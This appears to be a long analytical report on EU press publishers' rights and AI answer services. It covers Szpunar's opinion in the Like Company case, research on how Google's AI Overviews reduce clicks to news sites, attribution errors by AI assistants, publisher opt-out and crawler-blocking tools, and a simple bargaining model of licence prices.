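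Opponents of that reading can argue that legislators adopted the exception in 2019 for analysis, and that a model which writes articles competes with the people whose work it learned from. Szpunar tested his interpretation against the three-step test, an international rule that limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. He acknowledged that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, but noted the considerable costs of negotiating individual licences. He concluded that the test did not require a narrower exception. Schrepel, a competition scholar, objects that the opinion contains 34 numbered points with claims about the market, 18 of them without a source, although he accepts that several are standard.

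The exception does not let developers gather text from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or circumvent technical protection. They must also respect a reservation, which for online material has to be machine-readable, meaning a crawler can process it without human help. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts robots.txt for this purpose, as well as Google-Extended, a name that a website can list in that file to refuse certain uses by Google's AI. A sentence in a site's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

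A newspaper may find it hard to check whether a developer has respected its reservation. Szpunar refers to the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. But a summary of billions of pages is unlikely to mention any one article. A reservation on the newspaper's site also doesn't stop a crawler from finding an article on another site that reprinted it.

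Cornelißen reports that in November OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not apply to retrieval. Szpunar thinks Article 15 gives publishers no claim over training but may give them one over retrieval, which a publisher using only this signal has not refused.

### Four answers about one bridge

Suppose the bridge article is free to read and the newspaper blocks no crawlers. The service did not get round any barrier, so only the expression condition matters. The reporter opens with an ambulance driver who timed the detour one night with a stopwatch, then describes an engineer pushing a screwdriver into a cable that should have been solid, and ends with the council's choice between two repair plans.

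In the first answer, the service writes: "The bridge will close in March for eighteen months because its cables have corroded, and ambulances will need about twenty more minutes to reach the hospital." This sentence states facts in ordinary words, so the service needs no permission, even if every resident who reads it decides not to open the article.

In the second, it writes 250 words and links to the newspaper. It begins with the driver and the stopwatch, moves to the screwdriver and finishes with the two plans. No sentence is identical to the reporter's, but anyone who has read the article would recognise it, and few people who read the answer would need the original. The answer is probably a reproduction. The service could reply that the stopwatch and the screwdriver are facts too, and a rival newspaper could mention either. The newspaper's better argument is that the service also took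 the reporter's own selection and ordering of those facts. If the chatbot regularly answers questions about the bridge in this way, it probably also makes the article available to the public.

The third answer is the same retelling without the link, and the result under Szpunar's test is the same. The test depends on whether the reader still needs the article, and a link does not restore that need when the answer has already told the reader what the article says.

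In the fourth answer, the service combines six articles from different publishers, taking the closing date from one, the detour from another, the cost from a third, and so on. A resident who reads it may have no reason to open any of the six. But each publisher has to show that the answer recognisably reuses its own article, and a sentence or two of facts from each will not be enough. If the service had taken the opening scene about the driver, only the Portuguese newspaper would have an argument, which might still fail because the answer would reproduce only part of its story. A service that combines more sources is therefore less likely to need a licence from any one of them.

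Anyone can link to the article, because Article 15 excludes hyperlinks. A link can help a service that relies on the quotation exception, which generally requires naming the source. But that exception covers purposes such as criticism and review, so it would be a poor defence for a retelling that simply informs the reader. A link that brings some visitors may also reduce the damages a newspaper can claim or the fee it can reasonably ask for.

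A lawful answer stays lawful without a link to its source. The one-sentence answer would need no licence even if it did not mention the newspaper. Cornelißen sensibly advises developers to summarise facts and link to the source, but under Szpunar's test only the summarising of facts keeps them within the law. A newspaper can insist on a link as a term of a licence only if the service needs the licence, and a service that sticks to facts does not.

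### The objection that the test misses most substitution

*Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Kitson, Reuters, 2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for Google and said that an unfavorable ruling could help online media survive by forcing Google to pay fees. This probably overstates what publishers would gain, since Google could avoid the fees by making Gemini report facts in its own words.

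Publishers also complain that summaries replace their articles, but Szpunar's test covers that substitution only when the answer also reuses recognisable expression. A reader who wanted to know whether ambulances could still reach the hospital needs only the one-sentence answer, and the newspaper loses the visit just as it would after a full retelling. Szpunar suggests that chatbots may complement the press rather than replace it, but according to Schrepel he relies on almost no measurements. Schrepel found only one figure cited for the opinion's claims about the market, a statistic on searches that end without a click. It came from a marketing website, and Google disputes it.

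The cost of reporting strengthens the publishers' case. The Portuguese reporter may have spent three weeks obtaining the engineers' report and two hours writing the article. If the purpose of Article 15 is to protect the newspaper's investment, protecting only the wording leaves most of that investment unprotected. Rewording an article used to take a person some time, which gave the original a small advantage, but a language model can now do it in seconds.

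Szpunar argues convincingly that nobody should own the news. If Article 15 covered facts, the newspaper could stop every other news website from reporting the corroded cables until the end of 2028, because those websites are online service providers too. The council could not publish a rebuttal through a service that repeated the story, and residents would find it harder to learn that their bridge was unsafe. Newspapers would also suffer, because they routinely follow up each other's reporting.

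A legislator could try to avoid this by creating a right over facts that applied only to AI services. It would have to explain why a chatbot may not repeat what a rival newspaper may print, and define an AI service at a time when newsrooms use the same models. The judges in Like Company, however, are interpreting an existing directive whose recitals exclude mere facts from the right, and they could hardly read the opposite into it. Well before the opinion, Verfassungsblog (2025) published a similar argument that the legally correct answers would expose the lack of any coherent way to pay rightholders, which legislators would have to fix.

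The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, was more worried about a ruling that went too far. Its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* advised the Court, if it took the case, to answer the two questions about the chatbot's display together. It also asked the Court to keep retrieval distinct from learning, since a model does not generally learn from the pages it retrieves. Szpunar did both. The Society warned that a rash decision could do nothing about creators' consent or the distribution of revenue, and could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service.

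This warning applies more strongly to a broad right than to Szpunar's narrower one. If every factual answer required a licence, a small European developer would need contracts with thousands of publishers, which Google could afford more easily. Under Szpunar's test, the same developer could answer questions about the news without any contract, provided it respected access controls and avoided wording close to that of the articles. But publishers would then have less to sell, and the Society's point about revenue would still apply to any licences they signed.

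Publishers could respond by restricting access. Because the access condition applies whatever the answer contains, a newspaper behind an effective paywall can charge a chatbot company for access to its facts, even though it does not own them. This works best for information that nobody else has, because once a free website reports that the bridge is closing, the chatbot can get the news there. Restricting access also suits newspapers that already rely on subscriptions better than it suits sites like balatonkornyeke.hu, whose income depends on being free to read.

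## What publishers lose when an answer replaces a link

When a search engine lists the bridge article, the link brings the Portuguese newspaper visits, which earn advertising and subscription income. The link also shows searchers which newspaper published the story, even if they don't click. Each click leaves a record that the newspaper can count. A generated answer may do any of these three things less well, and researchers have measured the effect on visits far better than the other two effects.

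### Fewer clicks below a summary

For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the American research organisation Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 different Google searches. It reran each search in April, and 18 per cent of them produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. Users clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits to results pages without a summary, and on 8 per cent of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 per cent of visits.

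Searches with and without a summary differed in other ways, however. Google showed a summary for 60 per cent of queries that began with a question word, and people who ask questions may click less anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlling for the length and form of each query and each person's habits. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared, although the gap narrowed for longer queries. The researchers say that browsing records cannot show that the summaries caused the difference.

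In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) describe a randomised experiment they ran in January and February 2026. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop, and had them install a browser extension. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. For another 396, it changed nothing. Over 95 per cent of both groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

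About 42 per cent of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, the summary cut clicks to outside websites by 38 per cent, from 0.61 per search among people for whom the extension removed it to 0.38 among people who saw it. On the remaining searches the two groups behaved much alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference. Across all searches, the summaries cut clicks by almost a fifth, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search. Agarwal and Sen later revised the 38 per cent figure to 39.8.

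Almost all of the loss came from searches where the summary appeared at the top of the page, as it usually did. In those searches, the first-ranked result received 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23. The newspaper that broke the bridge story has the most clicks to lose if it ranks first for that story.

The extension sent a third group, of 295 people, to Google's conversational AI Mode, where they made only 0.36 clicks per search. Many of them uninstalled the extension or found a way round it, so those who stayed may not be typical. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

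Their participants were also fairly active internet users on desktop computers, and their clicks went to all kinds of websites. The experiment has no separate figure for news or for phones. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that the loss was concentrated in searches for information, which would include most questions about a bridge closure.

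Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a smaller loss for Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a default feature in the United States in May 2024, but did not begin doing so in the EU until early 2025. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with visits to their German versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. English visits fell by 5.45 per cent relative to German ones, and by 4.82 per cent in a similar comparison with French.

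Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so these figures average readers who could see the summaries with many who could not. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits fell by 12 to 14 per cent, close to the experiment's result for all searches. The comparison cannot rule out another event that affected only English-language readers. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of visits.

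Publishers' own figures vary more. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK's competition authority that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. That figure is a maximum from a company with an interest in the outcome, so it is weak evidence of the average loss. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, which found a median year-on-year fall of 10 per cent in visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, but Google launched AI Overviews only after the first two of those three years.

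### Searches that never produced a visit

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 72 per cent of searches with an AI Overview ended without a click on an outside website. When the extension removed the summaries, 54 per cent of the same kind of searches still ended that way. Out of every 100 searches, the summaries therefore accounted for about 18 of the 72 that ended without a click. The other 54 would not have sent a visitor to a publisher or any other outside site.

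Suppose 10,000 people search for news of the bridge in a month, and each time Google shows an AI Overview that draws on the newspaper's article. The table below uses the experiment's rates to estimate how many visits the newspaper loses, rather than counting every search as a lost visit, as the newspaper might. It assumes that the newspaper normally gets one in five of the clicks from these searches.

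| | Ordinary results only | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Searches with no click | 5,400 | 7,200 |
| Clicks to all websites | 6,100 | 3,800 |
| Clicks to the newspaper | 1,220 | 760 |

The newspaper has lost 460 visits, or about €14 in advertising and half a subscriber at the invented rates used earlier. The loss depends heavily on the newspaper's share of the clicks. If no other site had the engineers' report and the newspaper drew four clicks in five, it would lose 1,840 visits.

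The loss is harder to estimate for a chatbot, because the experiment gives no base rate for people who don't start from a search page. If all 10,000 people asked a chatbot that sends nobody to the site, and all of them would otherwise have used ordinary search results, the newspaper would lose 1,220 visits. If only one in ten would have searched, it would lose 122. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research in which people who took up chatbots did less conventional searching and visited smaller websites less, so chatbots replace some visits, but the newspaper can't tell from this where its loss falls between 122 and 1,220.

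Answers that replaced no visit may still be valuable to Google, which can sell advertising beside them, and an exclusive right lets a publisher ask for payment without proving a loss. But the right must first cover the use. The median summary in Pew's sample was 67 words long, closer in length to the one-sentence answer about the ambulances than to the 250-word retelling. If most AI Overviews give a few facts in plain words, they don't meet the expression condition in Szpunar's test, even though they reduce visits to newspapers' sites.

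### Google's reply

Google says that its AI features have not reduced traffic to the web as a whole. In August 2025 Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in a post for Google that total clicks on unpaid results were "relatively stable" from year to year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", those where the user does not quickly return to the results page. She said people were searching more, and that reports of dramatic losses often rested on flawed methods or on changes that came before the AI features. She gave no figures. Reid has since said that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, where someone opens a page for a quick fact and leaves, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*.

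Newspapers could lose a lot of traffic even if total clicks stay stable. Reid herself wrote that users were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, and that some sites were losing traffic as a result. Total clicks might also have grown without the summaries.

Her claim that people search more is easier to check. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Over two weeks, people whose summaries were removed made about 7.6 more outside clicks each on the affected searches than the unchanged group, which averaged 16. Any extra searching in that time did not make up for the lost clicks.

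The revised version of Agarwal and Sen's paper also tests the claim that summaries mainly absorb worthless visits. If they did, the clicks that came back when the summaries disappeared should have been worse than the rest. Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups about four in ten clicks led back to the results page and about 18 per cent of visits ended within ten seconds, and that time spent on the site did not differ significantly. The additional clicks made up more than a third of all clicks on these searches in the group without summaries, so if most had been bounces, the two groups' averages should have differed. When Agarwal and Sen switched the two groups after the first two weeks, the pattern of clicks switched too.

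On 1 December 2026 Google gave site owners data on clicks from its AI features. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, quotes its statement that, among sites whose links appear in those features daily, half have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Google showed a link to the site. The same day, Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported a check of ten sites in which AI features had less than half the click-through rate of web search. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, saw lower rates for AI features on most of the sites he examined, but warned that they were not a fair sample of the web. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through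 Rates Aren't All Bad*, found site owners reporting worse, equal and better rates.

Google's statement could be true without showing whether AI summaries displace clicks. The rate covers people who saw a link in an AI feature. It leaves out the clicks that ordinary results would have received without the summary, and publishers complain about losing those clicks.

Google could answer the question by hiding AI Overviews from a random sample of users for a year, long enough for search habits to change, and publishing the number of searches and clicks to news sites in each group, separately for phones and computers and for each country. It would also need to publish how many visits led straight back to the results page. Publishers would have to supply the rest, such as how often these visitors read a second article or subscribe. The results would support Reid's account if users who saw the summaries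 made fewer visits to news sites but read and subscribed as much as the other group.

In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta refused to order an opt-out that would have let publishers withhold their articles from Google's AI products, noting that no publisher had testified. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) argues that the Agarwal and Sen experiment now supplies the missing evidence. The experiment shows that summaries cause people to click less, but it does not measure how much any newspaper lost, which a court or regulator would probably also want to know.

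### Why snippets gave a different result

Snippets brought publishers some visits and replaced others. Visits to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker in which traffic to other publishers fell after Google News removed articles from the Associated Press, a news agency. But Chapekis and colleagues cite earlier research in which summary boxes and similar features on search pages reduced clicks.

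These findings do not conflict with the experiment, because they concern the removal of different things. Spanish readers lost a whole service that listed links to the news, while Agarwal and Sen's participants kept the full list of links and lost only the answer above it. A Google results page without an AI Overview still helps people find the bridge article. Taking away the search engine altogether would be a closer parallel to Spain, and publishers would surely lose visits.

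Snippets and AI answers are most alike when a reader wants a single fact. A snippet that gives the closing date satisfies that reader as well as a generated sentence does, and Reid points out that Google's older answer boxes, such as sports scores, had the same effect. A reader who wants more has a reason to click, because the snippet about the bridge leaves out the ambulances, but an AI service can answer that question and follow-up questions too.

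Generated answers create some visits. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside AI Overviews supplied about 8 per cent of clicks. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that the site made this estimate after opting out of the features. Clicks on its ordinary listings may have risen afterwards, in which case some of those readers would have come anyway. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews, but Reddit is one of the sites Google's summaries cite most, and few newspapers can expect to be cited as often.

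### Whether the answer names the newspaper

A resident who reads an AI answer about a local bridge may notice which newspaper reported the story and subscribe later, even without opening the article. When readers don't visit the newspaper's site, its name in the answer is all they see of the newspaper.

The main audit of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* lists the results. Forty-five per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Thirty-one per cent had serious sourcing problems (missing, misleading or incorrect attributions),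 and 20 per cent had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

The three kinds of sourcing problem would affect the newspaper differently. If the answer about the bridge names nobody, the newspaper gets no credit. If it names the council, the council gets credit for reporting it did not do. A misleading attribution can do more harm, because the assistant might wrongly tell residents that the newspaper had reported a collapse, much as Google's chatbot invented a pool for the dolphins. Those residents may then trust the newspaper less without ever visiting its site.

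The 31 per cent figure is a weak guide to how often assistants misattribute news now. The assessors worked for news organisations, so they had the expertise to judge the answers but also an interest in the result. Assistants did somewhat better than in an earlier BBC study, and developers have replaced many of their models since October 2025. Google has also moved links closer to the sentences they support.

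In Pew's data, 5 per cent of Google's AI summaries linked to news websites, the same share as for standard search results, but readers almost never clicked the links in the summaries.

### What a publisher can count

When a reader clicks a link, the browser usually sends the new site the address of the page they came from. Newspapers use this address, called the referrer, to work out how many visitors each service sends them.

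The most striking figures about AI companies also depend on referrer data. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, divides the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch by the number of visits that company sends back. According to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, Anthropic's crawlers fetched 286,000 pages per visit in January 2025 and 38,000 in July, when Perplexity's figure was 194. Search Engine Journal gives a range of 3 to 30 over the year for Google's search crawler.

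The ratio of crawls to referrals is a poor measure of lost readers. Training accounted for about 80 per cent of AI crawling in the year to August 2025, and PPC Land points out that training crawlers cannot send anyone to a website. A company that trains a model but runs no search service would have a very high ratio even if it had never answered a question about the news. Cloudflare found a much narrower spread of ratios when it looked only at news and publishing sites.

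The figures also change too fast to reflect what readers do. AI World's *Internet crawlers should give and take, by now they mostly take* (2026) puts Anthropic's ratio below 2,000 by June 2026. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), a software vendor's reading of Cloudflare's data, puts it at 484 in October, while Perplexity's had risen from 111 in January to 4,049. Anthropic had dropped below OpenAI for the first time, as ChatGPT's links stopped passing a referrer. A resident who follows a link from ChatGPT may now appear in the newspaper's records as someone who typed in its address. OpenAI's ratio can therefore rise even if just as many people click its links.

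Google's December data fill part of this gap for its own services. Site owners can see how often Google showed a link to their site in an AI feature and how many people clicked it. Google groups the searches by topic and says that showing individual queries would breach its privacy rules. Wilson-Beales notes that Google doesn't say whether the figures include clicks on the Top Stories headlines that sometimes appear inside AI Overviews, and that site owners cannot tell from the reports how much traffic the summaries have displaced.

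They also count only links. If an AI Overview draws on the bridge article but links to the council's press release, the newspaper's report will show nothing. The newspaper would have to type in the question itself to find out.

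## Whether a publisher can refuse

Suppose the Portuguese newspaper asks an AI answer service to pay for its articles. The service already has the bridge article, because a crawler copied the open page that morning. It has a reason to pay only if the newspaper could otherwise stop it from using the articles, by going to court or by blocking the crawler. Article 15 gives publishers a legal right to refuse some uses, but few will refuse if doing so hurts them more than it hurts the service.

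### What a refusal is worth

A party's outside option is what it has left if the negotiation fails. In a simple model of bargaining, the two sides split equally whatever they would gain from a deal compared with their outside options. Real negotiators may split the gain unevenly, for instance when one of them needs money quickly, but the model shows what affects the price.

In an invented example, a service would earn €10,000 a year from using a newspaper's articles, and the newspaper would lose visits worth €4,000 a year because some readers would no longer open them. The newspaper will not accept less than €4,000, and the service will not pay more than €10,000, so a deal creates a gain of €6,000. They split this equally, which gives each side €3,000 and sets the price at €7,000 a year.

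Now suppose the newspaper can refuse only by blocking a crawler that also supplies a search engine, and that blocking it would lose the newspaper search visits worth 20. Without a deal, the newspaper loses 20, while with one it loses 4 and receives the fee. A deal therefore makes the newspaper better off by 16 plus the fee and the service better off by 10 minus the fee. These gains are equal when the fee is minus 3, so the newspaper would pay the service 3 to use its articles. Google accepts no money for crawling or ranking, so in practice the result is a free licence, like the one German publishers gave it in 2014.

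Competition among newspapers also lowers the price. If rivals report the same facts, the service can answer most questions without the bridge article and gains only 5 by adding it. When the newspaper can refuse without losing anything in search, the price is 4.5, slightly more than the 4 that the visits it gives up by licensing are worth. If the service gained less than 4, no price would suit both sides.

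Even a price of 4.5 may be too high, because it assumes that the newspaper keeps its visits by refusing. The service can write its answer from a rival's report, and a resident who reads that answer may not visit the newspaper. If the newspaper loses the visits with or without a licence, signing costs it nothing and the price falls to 2.5.

Each of these prices comes from adding the service's gain to what the publisher loses by licensing, subtracting what the publisher loses by refusing, and halving the result.

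| Situation | Service gains | Publisher loses by licensing | Publisher loses by refusing | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service has no other source | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Refusing also removes the publisher from search | 10 | 4 | 20 | −3 (a free licence) |
| Rivals report the same facts | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Rivals report the same facts, and the visits are lost anyway | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The service may already use the facts for free | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

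The bottom row reflects Szpunar's test, under which a service may report the facts from an open page without permission. It assumes that factual answers already account for 8 of the service's gain of 10 and 3 of the newspaper's loss of 4. A licence for close retellings then adds only 2 to the gain and 1 to the loss. To charge for the facts as well, the newspaper has to stop the service from reading the page.

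### Asking crawlers to stay away

The simplest way for a publisher to refuse is to list unwanted crawlers in robots.txt. Each entry names a crawler and the parts of the site it should not access. Two short lines can ask GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, not to crawl any of the site. The file stops only crawlers that obey it and does not affect copies their operators already hold.

What the newspaper loses by refusing depends on which crawler it refuses. OpenAI's search and training crawlers have different names, so the newspaper can refuse training and still appear in ChatGPT's answers. If it refuses the search crawler too, it loses the links. Xictron, a web services company, argues that visits from AI search are too valuable to give up, and cites an estimate by the marketing software firm Semrush that one is worth 4.4 times an ordinary visit from search. That average is of little use to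 a newspaper that depends on advertising, because at the invented rates used earlier a visitor earns it about three cents in advertising, whichever service sent them.

Some publishers also put their refusal into a contract. *Publishers versus bots* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Candr Media, which publishes the product review site Trusted Reviews, is one of the first to adopt website terms that allow crawling only for search. Such terms do not block crawlers, but they might support a claim that does not depend on Article 15. The publisher would have to persuade a court that a company had accepted the terms even though perhaps nobody there had read them.

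### Refusing Google without leaving search

Googlebot collects pages both for ordinary search results and for Google's AI features. The European Publishers Council, a trade group, told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that a publisher that blocked it would lose visits to other websites without putting pressure on Google to change. Most publishers behave as if they agree. Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage* reports that websites are far less likely to refuse Googlebot in robots.txt than other crawlers. It also reports that Googlebot reached about 1.8 times as many distinct web addresses as GPTBot, and 167 times as many as Perplexity's crawler. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, but publishers' reluctance to block Google's is plausible.

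Google also offers narrower controls. One is Google-Extended, a name that a newspaper can block in robots.txt as it would block a crawler, although no crawler uses it. Googlebot still copies the newspaper's pages, but Google leaves them out of the Gemini chatbot and some AI services it sells to software developers. The newspaper keeps its place in search and loses only the links it might have had in Gemini. Blocking Google-Extended does not keep articles out of AI Overviews or AI Mode.

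Google-Extended also covers training and retrieval together, so a publisher cannot let Gemini fetch and link to its articles while refusing to let Google train on them. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that publishers asked for separate controls so that they could bargain over each use. Google replied that publishers would free-ride by keeping the visits from retrieval while refusing the training that makes the products possible. The CMA saw no evidence that it needed to split the control.

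Snippet settings do apply to AI Overviews. A website can use a page's code to tell Google to show no snippet or to stop after a certain number of characters. A ban on snippets keeps the bridge article out of the summaries, but it also leaves only a bare headline in the ordinary results, next to rivals that still show a line or two of text. Publishers are reluctant to give up those lines. Press Gazette's page with Ponsford's report on a publisher fighting bots is set to let Google show an extract of any length.

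Until 2026, publishers could not refuse AI Overviews and AI Mode without affecting their ordinary listings. In March, while the CMA was consulting on new rules, Google said it was developing an opt-out that would let them do so, and on 3 June the CMA made one compulsory. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their articles from both the training and the retrieval behind these features. Google may not rank a site lower for opting out, or get round a publisher's choice by acquiring the articles elsewhere. Under the notice, most of these duties start on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers opt out page by page.

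Google first tested the opt-out with a limited number of British websites, according to the Chinese technology outlet CBINEWS in *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will extend the controls to the rest of the world. The British rules protect publishers from any country, but only for answers that people in the UK see. The Portuguese newspaper could rely on them when someone in London asks about the bridge, but for its readers in Portugal it depends on what Google chooses to offer.

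A publisher that opts out loses the links inside the generated answers. In the earlier example, the newspaper received 760 visits from 10,000 searches with an AI Overview. If 8 per cent of those visits came from links inside the summary, as Agarwal and Sen found for all websites, the newspaper would lose about 60 visits by opting out. It would probably not regain the 460 visits it had lost to the summary, because Google could write another one from rival reports and place it above the newspaper's listing. Agarwal and Sen's extension removed the whole summary, which a single publisher can do only if Google has no other source.

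This makes the page-by-page control useful. The newspaper could withhold its exclusive story about the engineers' report and leave routine council news in the summaries. Google told the CMA that the control would mean constantly recrawling pages, at a cost to publishers too, but the CMA saw no evidence of this. It expected the control to help publishers whose sites mix articles they can realistically withdraw with others they cannot.

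The opt-out does not require Google to remove articles from models it trained before the publisher opted out. The CMA also lets Google keep using open-source datasets, although many publishers warned that these could contain the articles they had withheld.

### Paywalls and network blocks

A paywall stops a crawler only if the website holds back the text until a reader logs in. Some sites send the whole article and cover it with a subscription notice, which a crawler can ignore. Others let Googlebot through so that subscriber articles still appear in search. Google then has the full text without bypassing anything, so the publisher needs the AI opt-out as well as the paywall.

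The main drawback of a paywall is that it loses readers who will not pay. At the invented rates used earlier, just over three subscribers who stay for a year would replace the €300 that the bridge article earns from advertising without a paywall. A newspaper that local people read every day should find those subscribers more easily than a site that most people visit once.

Network operators such as Cloudflare carry traffic between websites and their visitors, so they can block a crawler before it reaches the site. They can check where a request comes from and how the visitor behaves, as well as the name sent with the request, to catch some crawlers that ignore robots.txt or are disguised as ordinary browsers. They miss others, and sometimes they block a harmless visitor. They also cannot admit Googlebot for search and refuse it for AI, because one visit serves both purposes. Some operators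 also let the site charge for each crawl.

A network block may also help a publisher in court, because it fits Szpunar's access condition better than a line in robots.txt does. Neither a block nor a paywall helps if a subscriber opens the article and asks an AI assistant in her own browser to summarise it, because the request comes from a reader the newspaper has let in.

### A "strong bargaining position"

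In point 235 of his opinion, Szpunar writes that his interpretation leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position" towards chatbot providers. Publishers can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers, and chatbots need the press to answer questions about the news accurately. Schrepel objects that the opinion never sets out either side's best alternative to a deal.

Szpunar says in point 227 that blocking Google's crawlers may affect a site's place in search, and he rejected implied consent for this reason. Schrepel thinks this is also why publishers cannot easily walk away from negotiations, while a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another. Losing search visits matters only when the other party runs a search engine, but any AI company can replace one publisher with another.

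Schrepel's objection was strongest for Google's AI Overviews before the opt-out existed. A newspaper could leave them only by blocking Googlebot or giving up its snippets, the situation that produced a price of minus 3. The objection is weaker for the Gemini chatbot, the product in the Like Company case, because Google-Extended lets a publisher refuse Gemini and stay in search. Szpunar accepts Google-Extended as a way to reserve rights against training, so point 227 probably makes refusing Gemini look more damaging than it is. But publishers may not have known this, since the CMA found they were unsure how the control worked in practice.

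The opt-out also strengthens publishers' bargaining position over AI Overviews, though by less than they might hope. Suppose that refusing now costs the newspaper 1 instead of 20, that the service gains only 5 from a licence because rivals have the facts, and that a licence costs the newspaper no further visits. The price is then 2. The newspaper can ask for money, but its refusal would cost Google little.

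A publisher's position could also get worse again. In May, Google announced changes that combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, and it told the CMA that Search is an integrated product, not a set of separable features. A publisher that opts out also loses its links in AI Mode. If most searches move there, opting out of AI will hurt a publisher almost as much as leaving search.

**Developers without a search engine.** Point 227 applies only weakly to OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Mistral. The newspaper can block their crawlers and keep its place in Google's results, losing only the few visits these companies send. Its bargaining position is therefore between 7 and 2.5 in the table, depending on its rivals.

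Schrepel's argument about replacement still applies. Szpunar is right that chatbots need the press, but they need it as a whole, and no chatbot depends on one regional newspaper unless that newspaper has something others lack. The Portuguese newspaper has the engineers' report to itself for perhaps a few hours. A news agency, or the only newspaper in its region, can hold out for longer. A publisher's block may also be incomplete, because ChatGPT uses outside search providers as well as OpenAI's own index, and the publisher's articles could reach the model through those providers.

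Publishers' advantage over these companies may shrink as the companies grow. If many people start to look for news on ChatGPT and it sends newspapers a useful number of readers, refusing OpenAI will mean losing those readers, just as refusing Google does now. Publishers probably have their best chance of a good price from a service that needs fresh news and does not yet send them many visitors.

### The competition cases

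Schrepel also criticises Szpunar for leaving out the work of competition authorities. The French, German, Spanish, UK and EU authorities have all examined negotiations between publishers and Google since 2020, and according to Schrepel none has found that publishers can bargain effectively. The French authority's decisions led to fines. The newer cases concern a form of tying, which means offering one thing only to those who accept another. Publishers say that Google shows their articles in search only if they also let it use the articles for AI answers.

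In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI, including YouTube videos for training. EU law forbids a dominant company from imposing unfair terms on businesses that depend on it, or using its dominance to put rivals at a disadvantage. The publishers' complaint can fit either rule, because they have to accept terms they would refuse from a smaller company, and Google gets for free what OpenAI may have to buy. According to a European Parliamentary Research Service note (2025), publishers object that Google takes their articles without consent or direct payment, offers no opt-out, and increasingly sells advertising in the summaries. The note also mentions a complaint to the German authorities by an alliance of media and digital organisations.

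Google's opt-out has since become part of the case. According to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), which draws on Reuters, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they plan to use the opt-out and what commercial factors affect their decision. The questionnaire also covered the May changes to Google's search box. If publishers answer that they cannot afford to opt out, the Commission will have evidence that the opt-out does not give them a real choice.

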